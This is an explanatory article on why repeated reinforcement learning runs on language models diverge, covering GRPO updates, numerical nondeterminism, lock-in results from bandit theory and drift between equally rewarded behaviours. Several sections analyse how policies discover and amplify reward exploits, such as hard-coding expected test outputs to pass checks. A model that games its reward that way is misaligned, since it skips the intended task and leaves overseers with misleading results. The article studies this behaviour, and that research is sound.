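# Seed variance and path dependence in reinforcement learning on language models

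## What differs between two runs of the same reinforcement learning setup?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For language models, it usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and fine-tuning on example answers. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, programming and using software tools, where a program can often check whether a result is right.

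Researchers call the language model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. An episode, which many papers call a "rollout", is one response sampled during training, together with its reward. Before a run starts, the developer fixes the recipe, which consists of the starting model, the prompts and the schedule for drawing them, the reward, and the algorithm and its numerical settings.

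Two runs of the same setup can differ in their random draws. These come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, so changing the seed changes the draws but not the setup. The trained models can then differ in important ways. For example, a model may learn a reward exploit, a behaviour that earns reward without doing the intended task, early under one seed but late or never under another. The spread of outcomes over repeated runs of the same setup is called seed variance.

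### One training step

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. At each step, the training program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy generates a group of responses to each one (64 in DeepSeek's case). A grader then gives every response a reward. DeepSeek's grader was a learned reward model. Other work uses a program that returns 1 if the final answer matches a known one and 0 if it doesn't. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes this version.

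Next the trainer works out how each response did relative to the rest of its group. This quantity is the advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the group. The trainer changes the weights to make a response's tokens (words or pieces of words) more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. To keep the change small, the trainer caps how much a shift in any token's probability can count towards the objective and penalizes moving far from a reference copy of the model. The changed policy then generates the responses for the next step.

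Luck in sampling affects how strongly a response is reinforced. In a group of eight responses with rewards of 0 or 1, a single success has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If four succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The same correct response is therefore reinforced more than two and a half times as strongly when the other seven fail as when three of them succeed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes a related point about the hardest prompts, where a few correct completions can carry a strong training signal. If all eight responses fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal through its reward.

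Suppose the policy produces a rewarded behaviour once in a thousand responses to a prompt, and no other response to that prompt earns a reward. A group of 64 responses contains at least one instance with probability 1 − 0.999^64, or about 6 per cent. Most runs will have nothing to reinforce at that prompt, but an occasional run will have a single success with a very large advantage. Two runs can therefore diverge at the first step, even with identical settings and no bugs in the code.

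### Where chance enters

Prompt order is the simplest source of variation between runs. DeepSeek trained on about 144,000 questions, and with a different shuffle, the policy trains on a given question at a different stage. Some developers specify the order in the training recipe, which removes this source of variation.

Token sampling is random by design. A setting called temperature controls how often the sampler picks a token other than the most probable one, and at zero it never does. Training needs a temperature above zero because it compares a group of responses to the same prompt, which would otherwise be identical. Each sampled token becomes part of the context for the next, so one different token near the start can lead to a different solution.

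Random initial weights matter less than in pretraining, because the policy starts from an already trained model. Runs can still differ in their initial weights when the developer adds new ones. PPO, the older algorithm from which DeepSeek derived GRPO, trains a second network to predict reward, and part of that network may start from random values. Developers who save memory by training only small added matrices, known as low-rank adapters, usually start some of those at random as well. Plain GRPO on the full set of weights adds no randomly initialized weights.

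Tasks with several turns add randomness from the environment. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) trains agents on a simulated shopping site and on household tasks, so it needs an environment seed.

Timing can also differ between runs. In the simplest arrangement, generation and training take turns. *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, by the developers of vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, uses this arrangement for a demonstration but notes that it "is not very common in large scale runs". Large runs tend to have some machines generating while others train. Network delays and the time other responses take, which no seed controls, can then determine which version of the weights produces a response and which update uses it.

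### Why a fixed seed may not repeat a run

Rounding is the least obvious source of differences between runs. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He and his co-workers point out that a text generation engine returns exactly the same bits when it is given exactly the same batch of requests twice. They therefore reject, for text generation, the popular explanation that results vary because the parallel cores of a graphics processor may finish in an unpredictable order.

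On their account, the variation comes from the batch size, which is the number of requests the engine processes together. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split a long sum into pieces differently depending on the batch size. Batch size changes with server load, so the result for any one request depends on what else is running.

Qwen3-235B, a large open model, gave 80 different answers when He's group asked it the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the group used kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

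Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured the same effect on 1,319 school mathematics problems, changing only the load. Qwen3-30B-A3B's output text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the counts were 484 and 16. Accuracy hardly changed (93.7 to 94.0 per cent for the Qwen model), so the score alone would not have revealed the effect. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that outputs can also change when the operator divides the same model among a different number of processors.

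These tests turned off random sampling to isolate the effect of rounding. Sampling is on during training, where rounding slightly changes token probabilities. Occasionally the change is enough for the same random number to select a different token, and the two responses diverge from there.

Setting a seed does not always make two runs identical. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical seeding function, which covers the random generators of Python and two numerical libraries and has an optional switch for deterministic arithmetic that may not cover every operation. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers but not the probabilities the sampler applies them to. It may not even fix which response gets which number, because the standard sampling function is itself nondeterministic under batching, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible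 RL Training* (2025).

In *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, the documentation of the open-source training library verl, Hu, Huang and colleagues warn that two runs with identical configurations can give different reward curves by default. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* acknowledges that each of its original main results comes from one run with seed 0, and it does not claim that its distributed kernels or asynchronous environments are bitwise deterministic.

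A training run can be repeated exactly with enough work. LMSYS, the group behind the SGLang engine, trained Qwen3-8B twice and got identical curves. Besides seeding, this required batch-independent kernels, a sampler that derives each draw from the seed and the input, a different attention routine for the weight updates, and a fixed method of communication between processors. Text generation slowed by about 34 per cent on average. Hu and colleagues, whose library has an option for exact repetition, put the typical loss of throughput at 10 to 30 per cent, or more with a learned reward model, and advise against using the option in production.

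Exact reproducibility now reduces speed less than it used to. Xin and colleagues replayed all 512 of their test episodes bit for bit on models of up to 70 billion parameters, at 84 to 92 per cent of the standard engine's throughput, but they guarantee this only within one fixed deployment. Training with external tools is even harder to reproduce because the tools' response times vary, and Hu and colleagues regard the resulting disorder as inherent to such tasks. All these measurements concern open models and may not apply to the training of proprietary frontier systems.

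Rounding differences can make training fail, as well as making runs diverge from one another. The engine that generates responses and the program that updates the weights often use different kernels, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token under the same weights, according to vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026). The trainer then updates one policy using responses from a slightly different one. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch, but training went smoothly when the generator and trainer matched bit for bit. Xin and colleagues report the same pattern on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with the standard engine and reached 0.843 with their own. Both comparisons used only one run per condition, so chance could have affected the results, though two groups finding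 the same pattern independently makes chance a less likely explanation.

A bit-for-bit replay of a run is useful for finding a bug, but it adds no evidence about what the setup tends to produce because it repeats the same result.

### Sources of randomness do not simply add up

The total spread between runs does not seem to be a simple sum of separate contributions from sources such as prompt order and sampling. The clearest measurements against such a sum come from pretraining. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained 300-million-parameter language models in which the only random factors were the initial weights and the order of the data. They trained five models for each combination and measured the standard deviation of the final loss (the average error in predicting held-out text).

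| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

If the two sources acted independently and additively, their variances would add, and the combined figure would be √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105. The measured figure was 0.0082, only slightly above what either source produced alone.

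A standard deviation estimated from five runs is itself uncertain by roughly a third, so these fifteen models cannot rule out plain addition by themselves. Kim and colleagues also rely on earlier studies, which found that a small amount of instability is enough to cause most of the variance in a network's final loss. A plausible reading is that training amplifies small differences up to a certain level, so that runs that begin slightly apart end up about as far apart as runs that begin far apart, and a second disturbance adds little.

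If reinforcement learning behaves the same way, which these experiments did not test, fixing the prompt order will not make runs much more consistent while token sampling stays random. Rounding alone might produce most of the spread. Assigning each source a percentage of the variance would also make no sense.

Separately trained models can have nearly the same average loss, with a standard deviation of 0.008 on a loss of about 3.6, and still make different predictions. Kim and colleagues also averaged the predictions of three separately trained 300-million-parameter models, and the combination did better than the limit they had extrapolated for a single model of unlimited size. Averaging can only help if the models make different errors. Varying either the initial weights or the data order gave most of the benefit.

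### Variation, order and self-reinforcement

Three claims about training runs can each be true without the others: outcomes vary between runs, outcomes depend on the order of events, and early events reinforce themselves. People who discuss seeds often conflate these claims.

Runs can end differently even when the order of episodes doesn't matter. If the final model depended only on how many episodes of each kind a run contained, a new seed would change those totals and so the model, but shuffling the episodes within a run would change nothing. Order can matter even when the effects of early events fade. If later updates partly overwrite earlier ones, the last episodes have the most influence. Self-reinforcement can occur without making runs differ. If a rewarded behaviour is so common in the starting model that every run reinforces it within a few steps, all the runs build on it and end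 up alike.

Ten runs that end differently show that there is seed variance, but not what causes it. The number of runs needed to establish seed variance is a separate statistical question. It is easier to overlook that ten runs with the same outcome don't show that the course of training was unimportant, since all ten may have taken the same course.

This topic is usually called path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define it as "the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of the training process" and to the dynamics of training. This definition covers all three claims. They divide path dependence into several properties, including variance across random seeds, sensitivity to early interventions, whether models fall into a few distinct clusters, and whether a model stays in its cluster once there. They group these properties on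 the hypothesis that the properties go together, but say that they have not proved this and that the properties may vary separately. A narrower usage, which is easier to test, limits "path dependence" to the sensitivity of the final model to the course training took, such as which behaviours the trainer reinforced first.

One of their hypothetical cases shows why the parts should be kept separate. Two runs develop different internal features, and for most of training the difference looks permanent. Then a more powerful feature forms in both runs and wipes out the earlier ones. Anyone who compared the runs halfway through training would have reported strong path dependence, even though the final models are the same.

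Hebbar and Hubinger were mostly agnostic about how path-dependent training is, and their readers offered evidence for both sides. One pointed out that induction heads, which are small mechanisms for continuing repeated patterns, form consistently and at around the same point in training across a range of models. Another doubted that one answer holds for all of machine learning and noted that different seeds often give quite different results in reinforcement learning.

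Another reply offered a reason for that. Its author expected the main safety-relevant path dependence in future systems to come from a model's behaviour affecting its own training data. This happens by default in reinforcement learning but not in ordinary pretraining on fixed text.

In reinforcement learning of the kind described here, the data are on-policy, meaning that the current policy generates them. Once an update differs between two runs, the next responses come from different distributions, the grader scores different text, and so the following update differs too. In supervised training, the examples exist before the run begins, so a new seed may change their order but the model still gets the same ones. This argument is based on how the GRPO step works, not on measurements.

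Once the policies of two runs differ, the gap may widen, or the shared prompts and grader may pull the policies back together. In either case, the runs no longer share a training set, because each policy generates its own episodes. In supervised training, an example used at step 500 of one run also exists for the other, perhaps at step 9,000, but an episode from step 500 of a reinforcement learning run may have no counterpart in the other run.

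## Why can a chance early discovery reinforce itself?

A trainer can reinforce a reward exploit only after the policy has produced it, so chance first affects whether and when a run discovers the exploit. Let p be the probability that a single episode contains the exploit. If p stays constant until the exploit first appears, the probability that a run of N episodes never samples it is (1 − p)^N, which is approximately exp(−pN) for small p.

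*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained open Qwen models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. By default, each step uses 16 prompts with 16 responses each, or 256 episodes, so a 300-step run has 76,800 episodes.

| Propensity p | Expected sightings in 76,800 episodes | Runs that never sample the exploit | Average wait for the first sighting |
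|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.08 | 93% | 3,900 steps |
| 0.00001 | 0.8 | 46% | 390 steps |
| 0.0001 | 8 | fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 39 steps |
| 0.001 | 77 | practically none | 4 steps |

Whether a run finds the exploit is a matter of chance only when pN is near one. Almost every run misses it when pN is well below one, and almost every run finds it when pN is well above one, where chance mainly affects the timing. At p = 0.0001, for example, one run in ten finds the exploit within about four steps, and another one in ten takes more than 90.

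An exploit that the grader rewards only half the time gives the trainer half as many successes to reinforce, so the relevant quantity is exposure, which is propensity multiplied by the chance that the grader rewards the behaviour. Also, p rarely stays constant, because training on everything else changes it too. Suppose it starts at 0.0001 and halves every 50 steps as the policy gets better at the intended task. The exploit is then expected to appear fewer than 2 times over the run, compared with about 8 if p stayed constant, and in about 16 per cent of runs it never appears. Most of the chances come early, so an exploit that doesn't appear early in a run may never appear.

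### How one success leads to the next

Suppose a policy can respond to a prompt in only two ways. It can use an exploit, which earns a reward of 1, or do anything else, which earns 0. The policy uses a softmax to turn scores into probabilities. With two behaviours, a single number describes the policy, the log-odds θ = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the exploit.

Now apply one GRPO step to a group of G responses, k of which use the exploit. From the advantage formula, each success has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each failure −√(k/(G − k)). A small rise in θ increases the log-probability of a success at rate 1 − p and decreases that of a failure at rate p. Multiplying each advantage by its rate and averaging over the group makes p cancel, which leaves

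change in θ = η √(k(G − k)) / G

where η is the learning rate. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a general version of this identity, which holds for any policy with 0/1 rewards. The square root divided by G is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

In a group of eight, a lone success has an advantage of √7 (about 2.65) and moves θ by 0.33η. Four successes move θ by 0.5η, so one success has about two thirds of the effect of four.

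While the exploit is rare, a group contains one success with probability of about Gp and almost never contains two. The average rise in θ per step is then about η√(G − 1) × p, so it is proportional to p. But p itself responds to θ at a rate of about p when p is small, because the same shift in log-odds adds less to a small probability than to a moderate one. Putting the two together,

rise in p per step ≈ η√(G − 1) × p²

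This is faster than exponential growth but much slower to start. The waiting time before takeoff is about 1/(η√(G − 1) × p₀), where p₀ is the starting propensity, and the first doubling takes half of that time. An exploit that is ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as long to take off, whereas under exponential growth the same rarity would only add a fixed delay.

Individual runs progress less smoothly than the averages suggest. With η = 1, one training prompt, groups of eight and a starting p of 0.001, the exploit first turns up after about 125 steps on average. That success multiplies its odds by about 1.39, so the average wait is 90 steps for the second success, 65 for the third, and so on. These waits add up to about 440 steps, with a standard deviation of about 180 between runs. The first wait alone accounts for nearly half of the variance. If all the runs were stopped at step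 400, many would be using the exploit heavily and many others would still look clean, although those would have learned it too with more training.

The p² law holds only when groups are small relative to the exploit's rarity. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the dynamics for very large groups, where a rare rewarded behaviour grows at a rate proportional to p^1.5, so a behaviour a hundred times rarer takes only ten times as long to become common. Growth differs because the advantage can be much larger in large groups. In the large-group limit, according to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), the better of two answers has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which is about 100 at p = 0.0001. The advantage is at most 2.65 in a group of eight and 7.9 in a group of 64.

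The p² law also applies again, whatever the group size, once other responses sometimes earn the reward. Rad and colleagues' equation for unreliable graders covers this case if we read "wrongly passed" as "honestly solved". If the policy's other responses succeed with probability s, the exploit's growth is proportional to √((1 − s)/s) × p². The square root is 3 when those responses succeed one time in ten and 1/3 when they succeed nine times in ten. So an exploit spreads fastest on prompts that the policy rarely solves honestly. When Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems, accuracy rose if the grader was better than chance and fell if it was worse, as the equation predicts. This result supports the predicted direction of change more than the exact exponent.

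### What the two-behaviour model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is generalisation across prompts, without which it couldn't explain takeoff in real runs. One of the two problem sets that Deng and colleagues used has 992 problems. At 16 prompts per step, each problem comes up about once every 62 steps, or five times in a 300-step run, which gives 80 episodes per problem. With p = 0.001, the exploit would have only an 8 per cent chance of appearing even once on a given problem, and the climb requires about twenty successes. Exploits do take over in such runs, so a success on one problem must make the exploit more likely on others.

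Deng and colleagues' simulator includes this effect. It keeps separate probabilities of correct, exploiting and other responses for each prompt. Outcomes sampled on one prompt shift the probabilities on all the others, by amounts the simulator learns from earlier runs. Once successes carry over between prompts, the relevant p is an average over prompts, and every episode in the batch can reinforce the same exploit.

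Transfer also affects which exploit becomes dominant. In one of their environments, the prompt shows a few example tests, and code that passes only those still earns full reward. At the start, wrong algorithms that happened to pass the examples were fairly common. Hard-coding the expected outputs was much rarer, but it came to dominate. A plausible reason is that hard-coding works the same way on every problem, while wrong algorithms differ from problem to problem, so learning one helps little with the others. Transfer also means that the initial value of p only partly predicts how long an exploit takes to emerge. Deng and colleagues found that the initial rate of exploitation did not by itself determine the onset.

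A lone success is also a poor sample of the exploit. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows formally that when a group contains only one success, the part of the update that favours success rests on that single response, so its peculiarities are not averaged out. GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage, so it reinforces the variable names and opening phrases along with the exploit. Two runs that discover the same exploit at the same step may therefore start by reinforcing different versions of it.

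The equations of Rad and colleagues have another gap where p is initially 0, because the behaviour then never appears, however long training lasts. A softmax gives every possible response some probability, so for a language model the practical equivalent of p = 0 is a pN far below one. Even then, training on related behaviour can raise p before the exploit has appeared.

The step counts in the example shouldn't be taken literally either, because most trainers use an optimizer such as AdamW, which rescales each update by the size of recent ones, and GRPO limits how far a token's probability can usefully move in one update. The example is useful only for its scaling with p, and only in the early phase.

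### Getting stuck with a worse option

The exploit discussed so far earns more reward than the responses it competes with. A chance early success can also favour a behaviour that earns less than another the policy has barely tried. This risks lock-in, where the policy samples the alternatives so rarely that further training seldom restores them.

Most of the theory comes from bandits, the simplest reinforcement learning problems, in which each of a fixed set of actions, or arms, gives a reward and has no further consequences. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a bandit with two arms, which give rewards of 1 and 0. They used natural policy gradient, which rescales updates to account for how the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. For a softmax policy, this amounts to dividing the update by the probability of the sampled arm, so rare arms get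 large updates and common ones still get substantial updates.

Every such method compares the reward with a baseline and makes the sampled arm more probable if the reward is higher. Chung and colleagues set the baseline at −1, below both rewards, so even the worthless arm became more probable each time the policy pulled it. They did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The policy settled on the worthless arm in 5 per cent of runs with the smallest step size, 14 per cent with the middle one and 22 per cent with the largest.

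They call this committal behaviour, meaning that the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, good or bad. They prove a lower bound on the chance that it only ever pulls the worse arm. If the policy starts with a 27 per cent chance of pulling the better arm, the bound is about 1 per cent at a step size of 0.1 and about 55 per cent at a step size of 1.

The policy can get stuck because the second-best arm gets positive credit, not because the updates are noisy. In a second bandit, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates can leave the policy stuck on the 0.7 arm. Baselines between 0.7 and 1 make the updates noisier but always lead to the best arm. Chung and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small simulated building of four rooms, where low baselines left the agent with poor policies that never reached the most valuable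 goal.

### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this into a general test. Force an algorithm to sample the same action a at every step, and watch how quickly the combined probability of all the other actions shrinks. The committal rate is the largest α for which

t^α × [1 − π_t(a)]

stays bounded as the number of steps t grows, where π_t(a) is the policy's probability of choosing a. If the probability of everything else shrinks like 1/t, the rate is 1. If it shrinks exponentially, the rate is infinite.

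Their theorem states that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. The chance of sampling the same action a at every step is the product π_1(a) × π_2(a) × π_3(a) × .... If the probability of choosing a different action at step t is 1/(t + 1), the product after T steps is 1/(T + 1). This goes to zero, so the policy eventually tries another action. If the probability is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the product converges to one half, so in half of all runs the policy never tries another action. Further training can't help those runs, because the better action never appears in their data.

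Natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate, and Mei and colleagues prove that it has a positive probability of settling on any given action. Ordinary softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, an algorithm with no advance information about which actions are good either converges no faster than 1/t or has some chance of settling on a suboptimal policy.

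The theorem assumes one state, a finite number of actions with a single best one, positive rewards without noise, and a policy that learns only from its own samples. Its condition is necessary but not sufficient, because an algorithm that never updates meets it with a committal rate of zero, yet never improves.

Later results for the ordinary method are more reassuring. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves that no action's probability falls faster than 1/t, so the method samples every action infinitely often and converges to the best one. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the convergence result to any constant learning rate, provided no two actions have the same average reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the convergence result to policies whose actions share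 parameters through a linear model, under conditions on the features.

A guarantee of trying something else infinitely often is little help in a run of 300 steps, though. If the chance of trying something else at step t is 1/(t + 1), one run in 301 would have tried nothing else by the end, and many more would have tried very little. In *Structure Matters*, Klein, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran ordinary policy gradient 2,000 times on a small problem designed to provoke committal behaviour. Only about 80 per cent of the runs came close to the optimum within the budget.

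### From bandits to language models

PPO, GRPO's predecessor, builds on natural policy gradient, and Mei and colleagues conclude from their theorem that having to try several seeds is an unavoidable consequence of its speed. They suggest running several copies and keeping the best. If each run fails independently with a probability of 22 per cent, three runs all fail about 1 per cent of the time.

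This argument doesn't apply directly to GRPO. If every response in a group shows the same behaviour and earns the same reward, GRPO makes no update. By the definition above, its committal rate is zero, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will lock in.

GRPO can also get stuck in another way. With the same rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the group average is far below 0.7 while most responses earn nothing, so the trainer reinforces the second-best behaviour. Once every response in every group shows that behaviour, updates stop, and the best behaviour stays at whatever probability it has left. If the best behaviour then appears once in a group, it gets the full advantage of a lone success, √(G − 1), however small its lead in reward, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Recovery is therefore quick once it starts, but the best behaviour has to be sampled again first. If its probability has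 fallen to one in a million, it will appear in only about 7 per cent of runs over another 76,800 episodes.

Some differences between language models and bandits can make early luck more likely to last, while others can make it less likely. A language model has so many possible responses that no run samples more than a tiny fraction of them, so a guarantee that the policy eventually tries everything is worthless in practice. But responses share parameters, so training on one prompt can revive a behaviour that has died out on another, which can't happen when every arm has its own separate score. The bandit results show that learning from one's own samples can turn early luck into a lasting difference, but not how likely this is for a 4-billion-parameter model, let alone a frontier system.

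In all these theorems, the "best" action is the one with the highest reward. If an exploit earns more than doing the task as intended, a proof that the policy converges to the best action is a proof that it converges to the exploit. Keeping the highest-scoring of several runs would then select a run that found the exploit. When the two earn the same, the reward doesn't favor either, and other factors determine which one the policy learns.

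### What weakens the loop

GRPO's penalty for straying from the reference model, the KL penalty, only weakly limits this reinforcement at the usual settings. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that the success rate GRPO settles at, if it settles, depends on the reference model's success rate, but the penalty still leaves room for large changes. In the standard form of the penalized objective, a behaviour with a reward of 1 can have its odds multiplied by up to exp(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.1 that is a factor of about 22,000, enough to take an exploit from 1 in 100,000 to 18 per cent. Deng and colleagues used 0.001 by default and 0.01 at most, which leaves almost no limit. The penalty also has no effect at the start, when the policy and the reference are identical.

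An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more responses. Chung and colleagues note that it can keep a policy from settling on a bad action, but the policy then never settles fully on the best one either. In the two-behaviour model, the bonus also raises the probability of rare behaviours, which early in training include the exploit.

Sampling from a different policy addresses the cause more directly, because the policy being trained no longer determines its own training data. Chung and colleagues prove that even natural policy gradient reaches the best arm when another policy does the sampling, provided that the updates correct for the difference between the two policies and every arm keeps a large enough chance of being selected. That chance may shrink over time, but it must shrink more slowly than 1/√t. Developers can't give every possible response of a language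 model a meaningful minimum probability. They can add responses from other models or from prompts that encourage variety, but this protects only the alternatives they thought to include.

Smaller steps helped in the two-arm experiment, but they also slow all other learning. A more selective option is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. A lone success in a group of eight then has 44 per cent of the effect of an even split, compared with 66 per cent when the division is included. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts, each with a single adjustable success rate, and found that GRPO improved the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The division helps rare successes of every kind, so a developer who drops it to slow exploits will also slow learning on hard problems.

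Larger groups have the most awkward trade-off. A behaviour and its better alternative are more likely to appear in the same group, where the trainer can compare them. An alternative with a propensity of 5 per cent appears in 34 per cent of groups of eight and 96 per cent of groups of 64. But if the number of prompts stays the same, larger groups also give the model more chances to find a rare exploit. Going from 16 to 64 responses per prompt raises the number of episodes from 76,800 to 307,200 and lowers the share of runs that never sample an exploit with p = 0.00001 from 46 per cent to 5 per cent. It also raises the largest possible advantage of a lone success from 3.9 to 7.9.

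Deng and colleagues found that sampling more responses per prompt can make exploitation start earlier, which they attribute to the exploit being easier to discover. But their runs with the largest groups also used up to four times as many episodes per step, so the comparison doesn't separate the extra chances to find the exploit from the stronger reinforcement it gets once found. Using larger groups with fewer prompts, so that total episodes per step stayed fixed, would keep the chance of discovery about the same while still strengthening the reinforcement.

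## What decides between behaviours that earn the same reward?

Most tasks have more than one response that earns full reward. A model can solve a geometry problem with or without coordinates, and two different programs can pass the same tests. The relative probabilities of such behaviours shift during training, and one can end up with nearly all the probability, even though GRPO gives every successful response in a group the same advantage.

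The reward can't determine which of these behaviours a policy learns. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that every policy with all its probability on correct responses earns the maximum reward, whether it uses one solution or a hundred. The outcome depends on the updates during training, through two separate effects. First, finite sampling makes each behaviour's share of probability change at random, which is called drift, after the similar process that changes gene frequencies in small populations. Second, under an ordinary softmax gradient, the more common behaviour receives the larger expected update.

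### How an even split breaks

Suppose a policy can respond to a prompt in three ways. Behaviours A and B always earn 1, behaviour C always earns 0, and each has its own score in the softmax. A GRPO step samples G responses, of which k succeed, n_A by behaviour A and n_B by behaviour B. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the formula for the change in the ratio of A to B is short:

change in ln(p_A / p_B) = η × √((G − k)/k) × (n_A − n_B) / G

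As before, the square root is the advantage of a success and η is the learning rate.

In a group of eight responses with four successes, the ratio of A to B stays the same if each has two successes, but rises by 28 per cent at η = 1 if A has three and B has one. When A and B are equally likely, the changes in the log of this ratio average zero, but 62.5 per cent of such groups still shift it. When half the group succeeds, the standard deviation of the change per step is η/√(2G), which is 0.25η for groups of eight and 0.125η for groups of 32, so quadrupling the group size halves the random movement.

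Once A is ahead, the changes no longer average zero. If A accounts for 60 per cent of successes, the expected change is +0.1η per step. This is smaller than the random part of each step, but it always points the same way, while the random changes partly cancel, so after about six steps their totals are equally large. Lochab and colleagues prove more generally that the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct responses is proportional to the gap between their probabilities, so the gap widens faster as it grows.

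The formula treats the advantage of a success as constant, so it overstates how much A and B move apart later in training. The advantage shrinks as the success rate rises and is zero when the whole group succeeds. A and B therefore move apart mainly while the policy still fails fairly often, and a policy that always succeeded would keep its existing split between them.

The larger the gap between the behaviours' starting shares, the less luck affects which one wins. Suppose half of every group succeeds and η = 1. By a rough calculation, a behaviour that starts with 55 per cent of the successes then wins about three times in four with groups of eight, and about 95 per cent of the time with groups of 64. One that starts with 60 per cent wins about nine times in ten with groups of eight, and almost always with groups of 64. Lowering the learning rate has much the same effect as enlarging the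 group, because the random changes average out over more steps.

### When the ratio stays fixed

The replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, is a useful comparison because equal rewards do preserve the ratio under it:

dp_i/dt = p_i × (r_i − r̄)

Here p_i is the share of behaviour i, r_i is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. The logarithm of the ratio of two behaviours' shares, p_i/p_j, changes at the rate r_i − r_j, so the ratio stays constant when their rewards are equal. If A and B earn the same reward and start with a 60:40 split, they keep that split while both displace C.

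Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026) show in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* how this differs from ordinary training. The replicator equation follows if each behaviour's score rises at a rate equal to its reward. An ordinary softmax gradient instead changes the score at the rate p_i × (r_i − r̄), which has an extra factor of p_i, the behaviour's probability. If A and B each earn a reward of 1 and C earns 0, and their probabilities are 30, 20 and 50 per cent, the average reward is 0.5. A's score then rises at a rate of 0.15 and B's at 0.10.

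Natural policy gradient removes the extra factor because its larger updates for rare behaviours offset how seldom the policy samples them. With finite samples, the log-ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded behaviours stays fixed in expectation, and only random drift changes it. Drift can still be strong because a few large updates are noisier than many small ones.

Rad and colleagues describe GRPO as following "replicator-style" dynamics, but their equation has extra factors of the same kind and gives a different result. In the limit of very large groups, where drift disappears, the correct behaviour with the highest initial probability takes over completely. The shares stay fixed only if the grader is no better than chance at telling good responses from bad ones.

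Lochab and colleagues compare GRPO to an urn whose contents change in proportion to what is drawn. In the classic version, one draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. Early draws have a lasting effect, but the expected share of each colour never changes, and the actual share settles at a random value between 0 and 1. If the urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, every final share is equally likely, so self-reinforcement alone need not eliminate either colour. GRPO in the example above is more extreme because its expected updates also favour whichever behaviour is ahead.

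Ahmadi and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Different sequences of rounds can produce the same text and so earn the same reward. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that a sequence that comes up slightly more often early in training gets more positive updates and so comes up still more often, which they call trajectory locking. They offer this as a possible explanation for lost variety, and state that they haven't proved that exact expected updates must always collapse.

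### Experiments with fully visible policies

Lochab and colleagues tested their account on a policy small enough to track completely, which chose among 20 tokens, three of them correct. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps from each of three sets of starting probabilities for the correct tokens, using five seeds per set.

| Starting shares among the correct tokens | Runs won by each token |
|---|---|
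| 33:33:33 | 3, 1, 1 |
| 41:32:27 | 5, 0, 0 |
| 57:29:14 | 5, 0, 0 |

One token came to dominate in every run. The winner was random when the start was even, but the initial favourite always won from either uneven start. The collapse was slower from more even starts. At the end, the entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) was 32 per cent of its maximum after the mildly uneven start and 16 per cent after the strongly uneven one. These values correspond to the winning token holding roughly 90 and 96 per cent of the probability on correct tokens.

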